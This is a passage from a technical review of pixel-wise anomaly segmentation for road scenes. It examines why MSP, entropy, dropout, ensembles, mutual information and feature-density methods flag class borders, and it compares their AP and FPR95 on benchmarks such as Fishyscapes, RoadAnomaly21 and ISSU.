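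Laskar and colleagues evaluated the same methods on 980 images of Indian roads, once on all non-void pixels and once on only the road and the anomalies. For PixOOD, a recent method that scores individual pixels, FPR95 fell from 39.4% in the first evaluation to 4.3% in the second. The anomalous pixels are the same in both, so the threshold for 95% recall is also the same. The whole improvement therefore comes from leaving out areas beyond the road, where PixOOD flagged a much larger share of pixels than on the road. AP rose from 20.3% to 93.1%, partly because anomalies make up a larger share of the remaining pixels.

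Before counting components, Chan and colleagues discard predicted ones smaller than 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 and 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21. They based these limits on the sizes of the smallest annotated components, information that a car on the road would not have. The filter removes many short border fragments, but it would keep a flagged border two pixels wide and 250 pixels long, even with the 500-pixel limit.

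The filter's effect varies greatly between datasets. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, it reduced MSP's false components from 23,134 to 199, but it also reduced the number of annotated components MSP found from six to one, out of 165. On RoadObstacle21, false components fell from 9,624 to 1,503. On RoadAnomaly21, they rose from 713 to 714. Deleting components cannot add a false one, so some other small difference between the two evaluations must explain the increase.

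The filter affects only the component metrics. AP and FPR95 use the unfiltered scores, so a method can have few false components and still flag thousands of isolated pixels.

Component precision, the share of a predicted component's pixels that lie on real anomalies, penalizes the same border error more on small objects. Suppose a predicted mask covers every pixel of a square object plus a rim five pixels wide around it. If the object is 100 pixels wide, 83% of the mask lies on it, and the detection counts as correct at a 50% threshold. If the object is 20 pixels wide, only 44% of the mask lies on it, so the benchmark counts the mask as a false alarm and the object as missed.

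Long borders can have the opposite effect. An unbroken flagged outline across the whole image counts as one false component, but the same outline broken into 40 pieces counts as 40 if the pieces are large enough to pass the filter. The number of false components is therefore a poor measure of how much of the image a method wrongly flags.

Results also depend on whether researchers pool the pixels of all images or evaluate each image separately. Hendrycks and colleagues evaluated each image separately and averaged the results because the pixels of all the images would not fit in memory. Angus and colleagues added up the counts across all images at each of 400 thresholds.

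Suppose two images each contain a dog of 1,000 pixels and 4,000 uncertain border pixels. In the first image, the dog scores 0.8 and the borders 0.6. In the second, the dog scores 0.3 and the borders 0.2. All other pixels score lower. Each image alone has an AP of 100%, because the dog outranks everything else. If the pixels are pooled, the first image's borders outrank the second image's dog, and the AP drops to 67%. Pooling is closer to how a car would use a detector, since a fixed threshold has to work in every scene.

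However, averaging per image can also make border errors more visible, because it gives an image with one tiny object as much weight as an image with a huge one. If border pixels get higher anomaly scores than many of the small objects, the per-image average can be lower than the pooled result, which large objects dominate.

### How many false alarms lie at borders?

No one appears to have published a count of how many false positives from an anomaly score lie within a given distance of a class border. Yuan and colleagues counted mislabelled pixels, which need not have high anomaly scores. Researchers instead infer how much borders matter from score maps, such as those of Hendrycks and colleagues, and from what happens when they suppress border pixels.

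Jung and colleagues show examples in which suppressing borders removes many false positives. A separate smoothing step then removes others that lie away from borders, so borders were not the only source of error.

Angus and colleagues tested a border filter that used standard image-processing operations, such as shrinking and expanding flagged regions. The filter generally improved performance, but only by about 0.001 on metrics that run from 0 to 1. The small gain is surprising because borders stood out in all their example outputs.

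Anomalies were common in their test data, which may be part of the explanation. The two main test sets had about 3 and 7.5 normal pixels for each anomalous one, while Fishyscapes Lost and Found has about 350. Removing false alarms improves precision much less when anomalies are common. But this would not explain a small change in FPR95 or AUROC, and Angus and colleagues do not say how much each metric improved. The filter may also have missed many border pixels or removed parts of the anomalies.

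Another explanation is that borders have the highest scores but account for few of the false alarms at 95% recall. MSP has an FPR95 of 44.8% on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found test images. If 81% of the pixels in a Cityscapes-sized image are normal, this rate means about 760,000 false positives. A ten-pixel-wide band along the borders would have to be about 76,000 pixels long to contain them all, or 37 times the width of the image. Many of the false positives must therefore lie inside roads, buildings and other known regions.

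This can happen when the network labels part of an unknown object so confidently that the threshold must drop well below the scores of most border pixels. Border errors should therefore reduce AP more than they raise FPR95, at least for a score that performs as poorly as MSP.

The recent paper *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* attributes small false components to road texture and to errors at boundaries. It removes both kinds by setting a minimum component size, but it does not report how many come from each cause either.

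### Small objects and changed conditions

The Indian road images that Laskar and colleagues used come from ISSU, a dataset they built to test how object size, lighting, camera and location affect anomaly segmentation. It uses the 19 Cityscapes classes and has its own training images, so researchers can compare a network trained on similar roads with one trained on Cityscapes. The anomalies include animals, tyres, traffic cones and deep potholes on the road or within about two metres of it. Common objects outside the 19 classes, such as auto-rickshaws and banners, are labelled void, so flagging them doesn't count as a false alarm.

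Small anomalies remain difficult even with suitable training images. Laskar and colleagues divided the anomalies into four groups by size and computed the component-wise F1 score for each group. The table shows these scores, in percent, for PixOOD and for EAM and RbA, two methods that work with whole masks and were trained with outlier images.

| Size of anomaly | PixOOD | EAM | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
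| Smallest | 22.4 | 17.2 | 11.9 |
| Small | 43.6 | 39.7 | 32.7 |
| Large | 51.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Largest | 20.3 | 68.2 | 69.9 |

The evaluation ignores anomalies smaller than 7 by 7 pixels, so the first row leaves out the tiniest objects. EAM and RbA do much better on large anomalies than on small ones. PixOOD does slightly better than both on small anomalies, but it often misses parts of the largest ones. A few extra pixels around an object lower the F1 score of a small object more than that of a large one. This may explain some of the pattern, but Laskar and colleagues did not test it.

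Poor visibility mainly affects the anomalies that are hardest to find. RbA's FPR95 was 3.4% in clear daylight and 74.4% in conditions such as night, rain and fog, while its AP fell only from 79.6% to 75.4%. RbA therefore still ranked most anomalous pixels well above normal pixels, but the threshold needed for 95% recall also flagged most of the normal pixels.

A change of camera had a larger effect on AP. Laskar and colleagues also annotated 1,140 video frames from an ordinary dashcam, with lower image quality than the training images. RbA's AP fell from 79.1% on the still images to 37.7% on these frames, and its FPR95 rose from 3.9% to 29.4%. EAM's FPR95 rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The frames also show different scenes and anomalies, so the camera may not account for the whole difference.

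Training on Cityscapes instead of Indian roads also caused a sharp rise in false alarms. UNO, another mask-based method, had an FPR95 of 3.0% on the still images after training on ISSU and 92.9% after training on Cityscapes. At a threshold that flagged 5% of normal pixels, the Cityscapes version still found 79% of the anomalous ones. Nearly all the additional false alarms came from lowering the threshold to find the further 16% needed to reach 95%.

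## Why Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles still flag boundaries

MSP, entropy, max logit and energy all come from one pass through one network, so a blurred edge and an unknown object can get the same score. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles compare the predictions of several slightly different networks. This comparison is meant to separate the two cases, since the predictions should all be ambiguous at a blurred edge but differ from one another on an unknown object. However, the predictions can also differ on the exact position of a familiar border, and they can all give the unknown object the same wrong label.

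### How to get several predictions

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on:

1. Train the network with dropout in some or all of its layers.
2. Run the same image through the network many times, with a new random selection of zeros each time.
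3. Average the softmax probabilities at each pixel to get the prediction.
4. Measure how much the runs differ at each pixel and use the result as the anomaly score.

Kendall and Gal interpret this in Bayesian terms. Many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data, and each dropout run approximately samples one of them. More training data leaves fewer settings that fit, so the runs should differ less. This is why the differences between runs can be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal used 50 runs per image, which they say can make prediction about 50 times slower.

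Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, built a dropout version of the DeepLab-v3+ segmentation network called Bayesian DeepLab. Dropout after every convolution made training too slow, so they put four dropout layers in the middle of the network, each dropping half of its inputs. They relied on an earlier hypothesis that the low-level features in a network's early layers are much the same in all plausible networks. With this placement, every run processes the image identically up to the first dropout layer.

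An ensemble averages predictions as Monte Carlo dropout does, but the predictions come from several networks trained separately, usually with the same architecture but different random starting weights. In *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Galesso, Bravo and colleagues (2022) trained ensembles of five networks, each on a different random 67% of the training data.

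### Splitting the entropy in two

Suppose there are M networks or dropout runs, and the m-th gives a pixel the class probabilities p⁽ᵐ⁾. Let p̄ be the average of these probabilities and H the softmax entropy. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + MI

The left side is the predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The sum on the right is the expected entropy, the average entropy of the individual predictions. MI is the mutual information, the part of the predictive entropy that comes from disagreement between the networks. It is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities, even if those probabilities are spread evenly across the classes, and high when each network is confident in a different class.

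Blum et al. and Chan et al. both print the mutual information formula with a sign error that adds the expected entropy instead of subtracting it. This is probably a misprint, since both describe their score as mutual information.

Mukhoti and Gal treat mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and predictive entropy as a measure of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty combined. If a pixel is half car and half asphalt and every network gives each class a probability of 0.5, the predictive entropy is 0.69 but the mutual information is zero, so a score based on mutual information would not flag the pixel.

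Kendall and Gal found some support for this separation. They trained a network on a quarter, half and all of the CamVid street scenes and measured how much its logits varied between dropout runs on the test images. The average variance fell from 0.00196 to 0.00166 to 0.00136 as the training set grew. On indoor photographs, the fully trained network had a variance of 0.0118, almost nine times as high as on street scenes.

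Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data, but their estimate of it for this network rose from 0.111 on street scenes to 0.264 on indoor scenes. They also averaged uncertainty over whole images from an unfamiliar setting, so the experiment does not test whether one unknown object in a familiar street scores higher than the borders around it.

Another result from Kendall and Gal suggests that the two estimates overlap. They compared a network that modelled only aleatoric uncertainty with one that modelled only epistemic uncertainty, measuring each network's precision as they removed its most uncertain pixels. The two precision curves were very similar. Kendall and Gal suggest that when a network models only one kind of uncertainty, its estimate partly compensates for the missing one.

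### Disagreement about the position of a border

Two networks can both recognize a road and a car but place the border between them a few pixels apart. One network then labels the pixels between the two borders "road", and the other labels them "car". The table compares one of these pixels with a mixed pixel and with an unknown object that both networks label "road". The probabilities are invented, and all classes except road and car have probability zero.

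| | Network 1 (road, car) | Network 2 (road, car) | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pixel | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Border in two positions | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Unknown object | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

Mutual information correctly does not flag the mixed pixel, but it is 0.49 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) for the other border pixel and zero for the unknown object. Adding networks does not necessarily fix this. If nine out of ten networks place the other border pixel on one side of the border and the tenth places it on the other, with the same probabilities as in the table, the mutual information is still 0.21 nats.

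Even a small shift in the border between networks produces mutual information. In the earlier example of interpolation between a road cell and a car cell, the difference between the two logits changes by 2.5 per pixel. If two networks place this border two pixels apart, the mutual information halfway between their borders is 0.42, counting only these two classes. If they place it one pixel apart, the mutual information there is 0.16.

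Small shifts like these are likely because annotators draw outlines inconsistently, so the training loss barely changes when a predicted border moves by one pixel. With enough training data, sufficiently flexible networks would all learn the same probabilities near the border, and the disagreement would disappear. This disagreement therefore counts as epistemic uncertainty, but it concerns the exact outline of a familiar object and doesn't indicate whether the object is unknown.

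The softmax also amplifies small disagreements at borders. Suppose two classes have average probabilities of about p and 1 − p, and the difference between their logits varies slightly from network to network, with variance s². The mutual information is then approximately

MI ≈ s² p(1 − p) / 2

For the same variation in the logits, a pixel where the classes tie gets almost nine times as much mutual information as one where the top class has probability p = 0.97. Some researchers instead use the variance of the probabilities, which is proportional to the square of p(1 − p), so the tied pixel scores about 74 times as high. An unknown object with a confident label therefore gets the same score as a border only if its logits vary much more.

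### Agreement on an unknown object

Networks get no feedback during training about objects that never appear in the training images, so their predictions for those objects depend on what they learned from other things. The loss also does not reward disagreement about those objects. Ensemble members usually learn from the same or overlapping images, with the same classes and architecture, so they can easily make the same mistake. Dropout runs have even more in common because they all come from one trained network.

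The surroundings can lead all the networks to the same label. Galesso and colleagues point out that a network relying on context could mistake a large animal in the middle of the road for a vehicle. In one of their examples, a network confidently labels an oversized telephone as a car. Other networks trained on similar streets would probably also have learned to associate large objects on the road with vehicles.

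*Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* shows a segmentation network labeling a bird as a person, splitting a dog between person, vegetation and terrain, and labeling boxes on the street as road. Ensemble members or dropout samples seem most likely to disagree on the dog, where several classes compete. The bird and the boxes get confident labels, so the predictions would have to differ much more for their average to become uncertain.

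Mutual information also cannot exceed the predictive entropy, because the expected entropy is never negative. If the averaged prediction for an object is 97% road and 3% car, its mutual information is at most 0.13. Using mutual information instead of predictive entropy can lower the scores of ambiguous borders, but it cannot raise the score of an object that all the networks miss.

Averaging can help when the networks are confident but disagree. If one network labels an object "road" with a probability of 0.97 and another labels it "person" with the same probability, each prediction has an entropy of about 0.13, while their average has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy of the average is the predictive entropy, so this improvement does not depend on separating out the mutual information.

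### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Even with an unlimited number of networks, mutual information would be a questionable measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the networks' probabilities for "road" rather than "car" are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a natural way to represent complete ignorance about the right probability. The predictive entropy is 0.69 and the expected entropy is 0.5, so the mutual information is only 0.19, compared with 0.49 for the border pixel in the table. Mutual information reaches its two-class maximum of 0.69 when half of the networks assign "road" a probability of 1 and the other half assign "car" a probability of 1.

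Expected entropy is supposed to measure ambiguity in the data, but the training data contain no labels for an unknown object. If every network gives a crate equal probabilities of being road and car, the formula counts all the uncertainty as ambiguity and none as the networks' lack of knowledge, even though the cause could be that they all generalize from known classes in the same way.

Blum and colleagues describe a proposal by Malinin and Gales to treat unfamiliar inputs as a third source of uncertainty, because aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are meaningful only for inputs that match the training data. Blum and colleagues tested this with a network that predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities at each pixel. Its AP of 34.3% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found was the best of the methods they compared, but its FPR95 was 47.4% there and 84.6% on Fishyscapes Static. It also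 needed void pixels as examples of unfamiliar inputs during training, and its mIoU was only 70.5%.

### Results for dropout and ensembles

The table shows results for mutual information and for the variance of the class probabilities. The Fishyscapes results come from Blum and colleagues, those for StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the rest from Chan and colleagues. All values are percentages.

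| Dataset | Method | Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, test | Bayesian DeepLab | Mutual information | 9.8 | 38.5 |
| Fishyscapes Static, test | Bayesian DeepLab | Mutual information | 48.7 | 15.5 |
| StreetHazards | Dropout | Variance | 7.5 | 79.4 |
| BDD-Anomaly | Dropout | Variance | 4.3 | 16.6 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Dropout | Mutual information | 28.9 | 69.5 |
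| | Ensemble | Mutual information | 17.7 | 91.1 |
| RoadObstacle21 | Dropout | Mutual information | 3.7 | 50.6 |
| | Ensemble | Mutual information | 1.1 | 77.2 |

On both Fishyscapes datasets, Bayesian DeepLab's mutual information has more than three times the AP of the standard network's softmax entropy. But Blum and colleagues also retrained Bayesian DeepLab with dropout and a smaller backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. Its mIoU was 73.8%, compared with 80.3% for the standard network. They do not report anomaly results for Bayesian DeepLab's own entropy, so the improvement could come from mutual information, from averaging over dropout samples or from the retraining.

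Bayesian DeepLab still produces many false alarms. At 95% recall on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, only about one in 140 of the pixels it flags is anomalous.

Blum and colleagues did compare predictive entropy and mutual information on the same network in another test, which involved finding mislabelled pixels in difficult driving images, including foggy ones. Predictive entropy had an AP of 73.8% and mutual information 70.4%. Predictive entropy's higher score is unsurprising, because networks often mislabel ambiguous pixels and mutual information is designed to ignore ambiguity. The result does not show which measure is better at finding unknown objects.

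Hendrycks and colleagues scored each pixel by the variance of its class probabilities across dropout runs, averaged over the classes. On StreetHazards, this gave a slightly higher AP than MSP (7.5% compared with 6.6%) but a much higher FPR95 (79.4% compared with 33.7%). One would expect this if the predictions varied a lot between runs for some anomalous pixels and hardly at all for others. The threshold for 95% recall would then have to be low enough to include pixels with almost no variance.

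On BDD-Anomaly, dropout variance had a lower FPR95 than MSP (16.6% compared with 24.5%) and a slightly higher AP. Trains are among the anomalies in that dataset, and a train can resemble a bus in one place and a building in another, so dropout runs may disagree more about it than about the objects in StreetHazards. Some StreetHazards objects, such as tractors, fit the single "vehicle" class well enough for every run to choose it. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test this explanation. Max logit beat dropout on every metric on both datasets.

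On RoadAnomaly21, Monte Carlo dropout did about as well as MSP on AP and FPR95. With a required overlap of 50%, it found 37 annotated components, eight more than MSP, but it also produced 1,391 false ones, almost twice as many as MSP. Dropout took almost 20 seconds per image, compared with about two seconds for a method that uses the same architecture without repeated runs.

On RoadObstacle21, dropout did much worse than MSP, with an AP of 3.7% compared with 15.7%, and it found only 13 of 388 components. However, Chan and colleagues used an older backbone for dropout than for MSP. Two other methods with the older backbone also did worse than MSP on RoadObstacle21 and better on RoadAnomaly21, so the backbone may account for some of the difference.

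The ensemble results are even harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues say that the ensemble's members share an architecture and differ in their starting weights, but they do not give the number of members in their description of the method or include the ensemble in their table of network architectures and mIoU values. The ensemble's AP is close to chance on RoadAnomaly21 and equal to chance, at 0.3%, on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images.

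The ensemble's score maps also seem unusually noisy. Without the size filter, the ensemble produced 1,528,861 false components on the 100 images of RoadAnomaly21, or about 15,000 per image, compared with about seven for MSP. Flagged borders are unlikely to break into so many pieces. The members' predictions may be nearly identical on most pixels, so that tiny numerical differences determine how those pixels rank. Whatever the cause, these results are weak evidence of how well a properly working ensemble would handle borders.

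### Do these methods reduce false alarms at borders?

Kendall and Gal's example images support the view that epistemic uncertainty is less tied to borders, since it is high where the scene is hard to interpret. In one image, the network fails to segment a footpath, and only the epistemic estimate rises there. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* also states that dropout methods reduce the border problem by separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but that they still cannot locate anomalies accurately. It cites earlier work that found many false positives.

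These claims are compatible with the benchmark results. Mutual information should reduce false alarms at mixed pixels, where the networks agree that the class is ambiguous, but not where they place a border in different positions. Without counts of false positives near borders, the size of either effect is unknown.

Borders between known classes are also unlikely to explain most of dropout's failure on RoadObstacle21. Only false alarms on the road count there, yet dropout produced 2,784 false components after filtering, almost twice as many as MSP. Chan and colleagues suggest that cracks and leaves can cause false positives and that gravel or wet asphalt may look too different from the training images. A network may have real epistemic uncertainty about a gravel road, but the benchmark counts this as a false alarm because the surface is a road.

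### Disagreement from different amounts of context

Galesso and colleagues tried to produce more useful disagreement by making predictions from different amounts of context. Many segmentation networks have parallel modules that process areas of different sizes around each pixel, and a final stage combines their outputs into one prediction. The method, MOoSe, adds a small classifier to each module and trains it on the same segmentation task. The rest of the network stays fixed, so the original segmentation does not change.

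The wider a classifier's view, the more it relies on an object's surroundings rather than its local appearance. Appearance and surroundings usually point to the same class for a familiar car on a road, but they may not for an oversized telephone on a road. MOoSe averages the predictions of the extra classifiers and the original network, then calculates MSP, entropy or max logit from the average.

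The table compares the entropy scores of a single network, an ensemble of five and MOoSe. All three use DeepLabV3 with the same type of backbone, and the single network is the ensemble member with the median AP. This comparison is therefore much better controlled than those on Fishyscapes and RoadObstacle21. The parameter counts and running times are for StreetHazards.

| | Single network | Ensemble of five | MOoSe |
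|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards AP | 11.9% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| StreetHazards FPR95 | 22.1% | 20.6% | 19.9% |
| BDD-Anomaly AP | 10.2% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| BDD-Anomaly FPR95 | 20.6% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Parameters | 40 million | 198 million | 43 million |
| Time per image | 113 ms | 583 ms | 121 ms |

The ensemble improves results slightly but consistently, and MOoSe does at least as well with a fraction of the computation. However, both use the entropy of the averaged prediction, which still includes the expected entropy. So although averaging helps, these results are not evidence that mutual information separates unknown objects from ambiguous ones.

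Galesso and colleagues checked whether the extra classifiers use different amounts of context. They covered objects such as cars, people and traffic signs with random noise and left the background unchanged. Classifiers with a wider view retained more of their accuracy on the corrupted objects, so they must have relied more on the surroundings.

In another test, every module in a network had the same field of view, which removed the differences in context. The extra classifiers still raised AP by 16% to 25% relative to the original prediction, depending on the field of view, compared with 28% when the fields of view differed. Varied context helps, but most of the improvement seems to come from adding and averaging several classifiers.

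MOoSe's predictions had more variance and higher mutual information than those of the ensembles, which Galesso and colleagues present as a sign of useful diversity. They measured both on the validation images of StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly, which contain no anomalies, so all of the extra disagreement was about known classes. A score based on mutual information would turn that disagreement into false alarms.

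MOoSe is particularly weak on small known objects. In one StreetHazards image, its classifiers disagree about an ordinary street sign, which raises the entropy there and causes a false alarm. A wide view of a small sign contains mostly other things, so the prediction can change with the amount of context even when the object is familiar. In a *Lost and Found* image, MOoSe marks only the borders of an obstacle, adds false positives elsewhere and does worse than the original network.

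## Whether ambiguity and novelty can be measured separately

Mutual information and expected entropy both come from the same class probabilities. Another proposal measures ambiguity with softmax entropy and novelty with feature density. A pixel's features are the numbers the network computes for it just before the logits, and feature density is how common such features are in the training data. There are usually many more features than classes, so the features can preserve differences that the logits discard. A fallen crate might get a high "road" logit even though its features differ from those of any road in the training images.

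### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, apply this proposal to individual pixels. Their method, DDU, needs only one pass through one network:

1. Train the network, ideally with a constraint that stops different inputs from ending up with the same features.
2. Run the training images through it once, and compute the mean μ꜀ and covariance matrix Σ꜀ of the features for each class c. These define one Gaussian distribution per class.
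3. For a new pixel with features z, compute the density p(z) = Σ꜀ p(c) N(z; μ꜀, Σ꜀), where N is the Gaussian density and p(c) is the share of training pixels in class c.
4. Treat a low density as a sign of novelty and a high softmax entropy as a sign of ambiguity.

Each class has a single Gaussian for the whole image. To check that this is reasonable, Mukhoti and colleagues compared the class means at pairs of distant pixel positions in PASCAL VOC. The means of the same class were much closer together than the means of different classes, regardless of pixel position.

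DDU took 264 milliseconds per image, about the same as an ordinary softmax network. An ensemble of three networks took 876 milliseconds, and five dropout runs took 1,577.

In the example maps, entropy picks out ambiguity and density picks out novelty, as intended. In two images, entropy is high along object edges, and the density does not indicate novelty. In another, the network mislabels a large patch. The density is low across the whole patch, but the entropy is high only at its edges, so an entropy score would miss the interior.

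These are only a few images, and the patch is an error in an ordinary validation image. The numerical tests also measured whether uncertain pixels were mislabelled, and DDU did better than softmax entropy, dropout and the ensemble at most thresholds. Mukhoti and colleagues did not test it on unknown objects.

### Are border features rare?

The features at a border between road and car may blend those of both classes. If the blend resembles neither class, a density score will flag the border, as entropy does.

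A novelty score based on distance from the class means can also flag object borders if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose each pixel has 32 features, which vary independently within each class with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between a pixel's features and its class mean is then 32 on average, and it is below 49.5 for 97.5% of pixels. Suppose also that a border pixel's features are the average of a random road pixel's and a random car pixel's. Their squared distance from either class mean is D²/4 + 16 on average, where D is the distance between the two means. If D is 10, the average is 41, which is within the normal range. If D is 14, the average is 65, and the border looks unknown. Training tends to pull classes apart, so improving the classifier could make border pixels look more unusual.

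Blends are also common in the training data. At 16,400 border pixels per image, as in the earlier example, the 2,975 Cityscapes training images would contain about 49 million border pixels. A sufficiently flexible density model would assign these blends high density. A model with one Gaussian per class may assign them low density, because each Gaussian peaks at its class mean and the blends lie between the means.

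Published evidence is mixed on whether density scores flag object borders. The DDU maps suggest that they can avoid doing so. But *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) cites earlier work for the view that segmentation features are prone to false positives at class boundaries. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* compares a hybrid score with ensemble entropy in three driving scenes. The hybrid score covers the unknown objects with fewer holes, while the entropy follows edges more closely. None of these sources reports how many pixels near borders have low density.

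*Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* (Shojaei Miandashti, Zou and Mehltretter, 2024) reports a different kind of false alarm when applying DDU to laser scans of streets. Softmax entropy was high along borders and on some distant objects, including a clearly recognizable traffic sign. Density marked whole bicycles, cyclists and cars as uncertain, although these are known classes.

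The density formula may explain part of this. It multiplies each class's Gaussian by p(c), the class's share of training pixels. If the Gaussians have the same spread, a class with a thousandth as many training pixels as road gets a thousandth of the density for an equally typical pixel. A bicycle can therefore look novel just because bicycles fill few training pixels.

Shojaei Miandashti and colleagues' own detector leaves out p(c). It flags a point if its squared distance from every class mean, scaled by that class's spread, exceeds the 97.5% cutoff. It flagged 97.6% of the unknown points and 3.4% of the known ones. They report a precision of 96.7%, which is consistent with these rates only if known and unknown points are equally common. At the same rates, precision would be about 23% if 1% of the points were unknown.

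### Results on driving benchmarks

Blum and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping from the features to a simple Gaussian. This lets it fit more complicated distributions. They left the segmentation network unchanged, trained flows on several of its layers, and used the lowest anomaly score across those layers, so a pixel counts as unknown only if it looks unusual in all of them.

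This learned embedding density had the best AP in the comparison on Fishyscapes Static, at 62.1% compared with 12.9% for MSP. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, its AP was only 4.3%, compared with 1.8% for MSP, and its FPR95 was slightly worse than MSP's.

Fishyscapes Static contains pasted objects, and the density score may partly respond to signs of the pasting. Blum and colleagues also built a dataset by pasting in objects from the web, with new objects every three months. Between the March and June 2019 versions, they made the pasted objects blend in better, for example by adding motion blur. The density score's AP fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while softmax entropy's AP hardly changed, going from 23.6% to 23.8%. The objects changed too, but the entropy result suggests they did not become harder to find in general.

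Chan and colleagues tested the learned density and the Mahalanobis distance on real photographs. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a pixel's features are from a class mean, relative to the spread of that class. The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent. The second row covers the *Lost and Found* test images, excluding those that show people or bicycles as hazards.

| Dataset | MSP | Mahalanobis distance | Learned embedding density |
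|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 5.6 / 40.5 | 32.9 / 8.7 | 8.9 / 42.2 |
| *Lost and Found*, filtered test set | 30.1 / 33.2 | 55.0 / 12.9 | 61.7 / 10.4 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 28.0 / 72.0 | 20.0 / 87.0 | 37.5 / 70.8 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 20.9 / 13.1 | 0.8 / 46.4 |

The learned density does very well in the second row and very badly in the last, although both evaluations cover only the road and the objects on it. The *Lost and Found* images show German streets in clear weather and were recorded with the same setup as Cityscapes. RoadObstacle21 includes snow, night scenes and many kinds of road surface. Chan and colleagues attribute the poor results to this difference in conditions, which affects methods that depend on the statistics of the Cityscapes images.

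As with dropout, flagging snow or gravel on the road counts as a false alarm even if its features are rare in Cityscapes. With a required overlap of 25%, the learned density found 243 of the 388 annotated components on RoadObstacle21, compared with 133 for MSP. But it also produced 10,972 false components, about 34 per image, compared with 1,494 for MSP.

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) found a similar problem with new scenes in surveillance video. It scored whole frames by the distance between their features and those of normal training frames. The AUROC was 0.71 on the dataset used for training but 0.51 on others, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Switching from nearest-neighbour to Mahalanobis distance made almost no difference, so the paper attributes the failure to features that encode the appearance of a particular scene.

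Density can also miss unknown objects. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe feature collapse, in which a network discards information that it does not need to tell its classes apart. The features of an unknown object can then fall among those of a known class, where no density model can separate them. One remedy is spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch differences between inputs. It can also help keep different inputs apart in networks whose layers add a correction to their input. Postels and colleagues found that such methods detect unfamiliar data well and scale to segmentation, but that their uncertainty predicts accuracy poorly when conditions change.

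The results depend heavily on the choice of network. Galesso, Argus and Brox scored each location by the average distance from its feature to the three nearest of 100,000 stored training features. They compared this score with energy and with the sum of the two, scaled to a similar range. The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a transformer. RoadAnomaly is the predecessor of RoadAnomaly21.

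| Dataset | Network | Energy | Feature distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | ResNet-50 | 28.6 / 63.0 | 27.8 / 54.7 | 33.6 / 42.1 |
| | ViT-S | 56.4 / 34.5 | 79.5 / 19.8 | 79.8 / 18.2 |
| StreetHazards | ResNet-50 | 23.9 / 19.3 | 15.3 / 25.9 | 25.1 / 14.3 |
| | ViT-S | 18.2 / 28.9 | 45.7 / 18.4 | 43.9 / 15.7 |

On StreetHazards, switching to the transformer made energy worse but tripled the AP of feature distance, so the improvement must come from the features. Galesso and colleagues attribute part of it to how transformers divide their features among several parallel heads. But their benchmarks do not include RoadObstacle21, so the results do not show whether transformer features also solve the problem of unusual road surfaces.

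*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests whether a feature looks more like known data or like artificial examples of unknown data, instead of measuring how rare it is. In principle, this could help with gravel, which may be rare in the training images but still look more like road than like an unknown object. The result depends on the choice of artificial examples.

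### A third kind of uncertainty

Malinin and Gales's third kind of uncertainty, distributional uncertainty, concerns unfamiliar inputs. To measure it, Blum and colleagues built Dirichlet DeepLab, a network that predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is.

The network's logits zₖ set the concentration parameters αₖ = exp(zₖ) of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. With two classes, parameters of 50 and 50 mean that each class's probability is almost certainly close to 0.5, as for a familiar but ambiguous pixel. Parameters of 1 and 1 also give an average probability of 0.5, but every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, as for a pixel about which the network has no evidence. MSP and softmax entropy cannot distinguish these cases because they depend only on the average probabilities.

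Energy can measure novelty separately from ambiguity, because the sum of the Dirichlet parameters equals exp(−E). Ordinary training does not directly control this sum, but the Dirichlet loss does, by encouraging concentrated distributions on known pixels and flat ones on void pixels, which are used as a proxy for unknown data.

The void examples alone do not explain the Dirichlet network's AP of 34.3% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, because another network that used them to learn an extra "void" class reached only 10.3%. Blum and colleagues also saw the Dirichlet network distinguish anomalies from unfamiliar-looking streets in their example images, which supports the idea of a third category.

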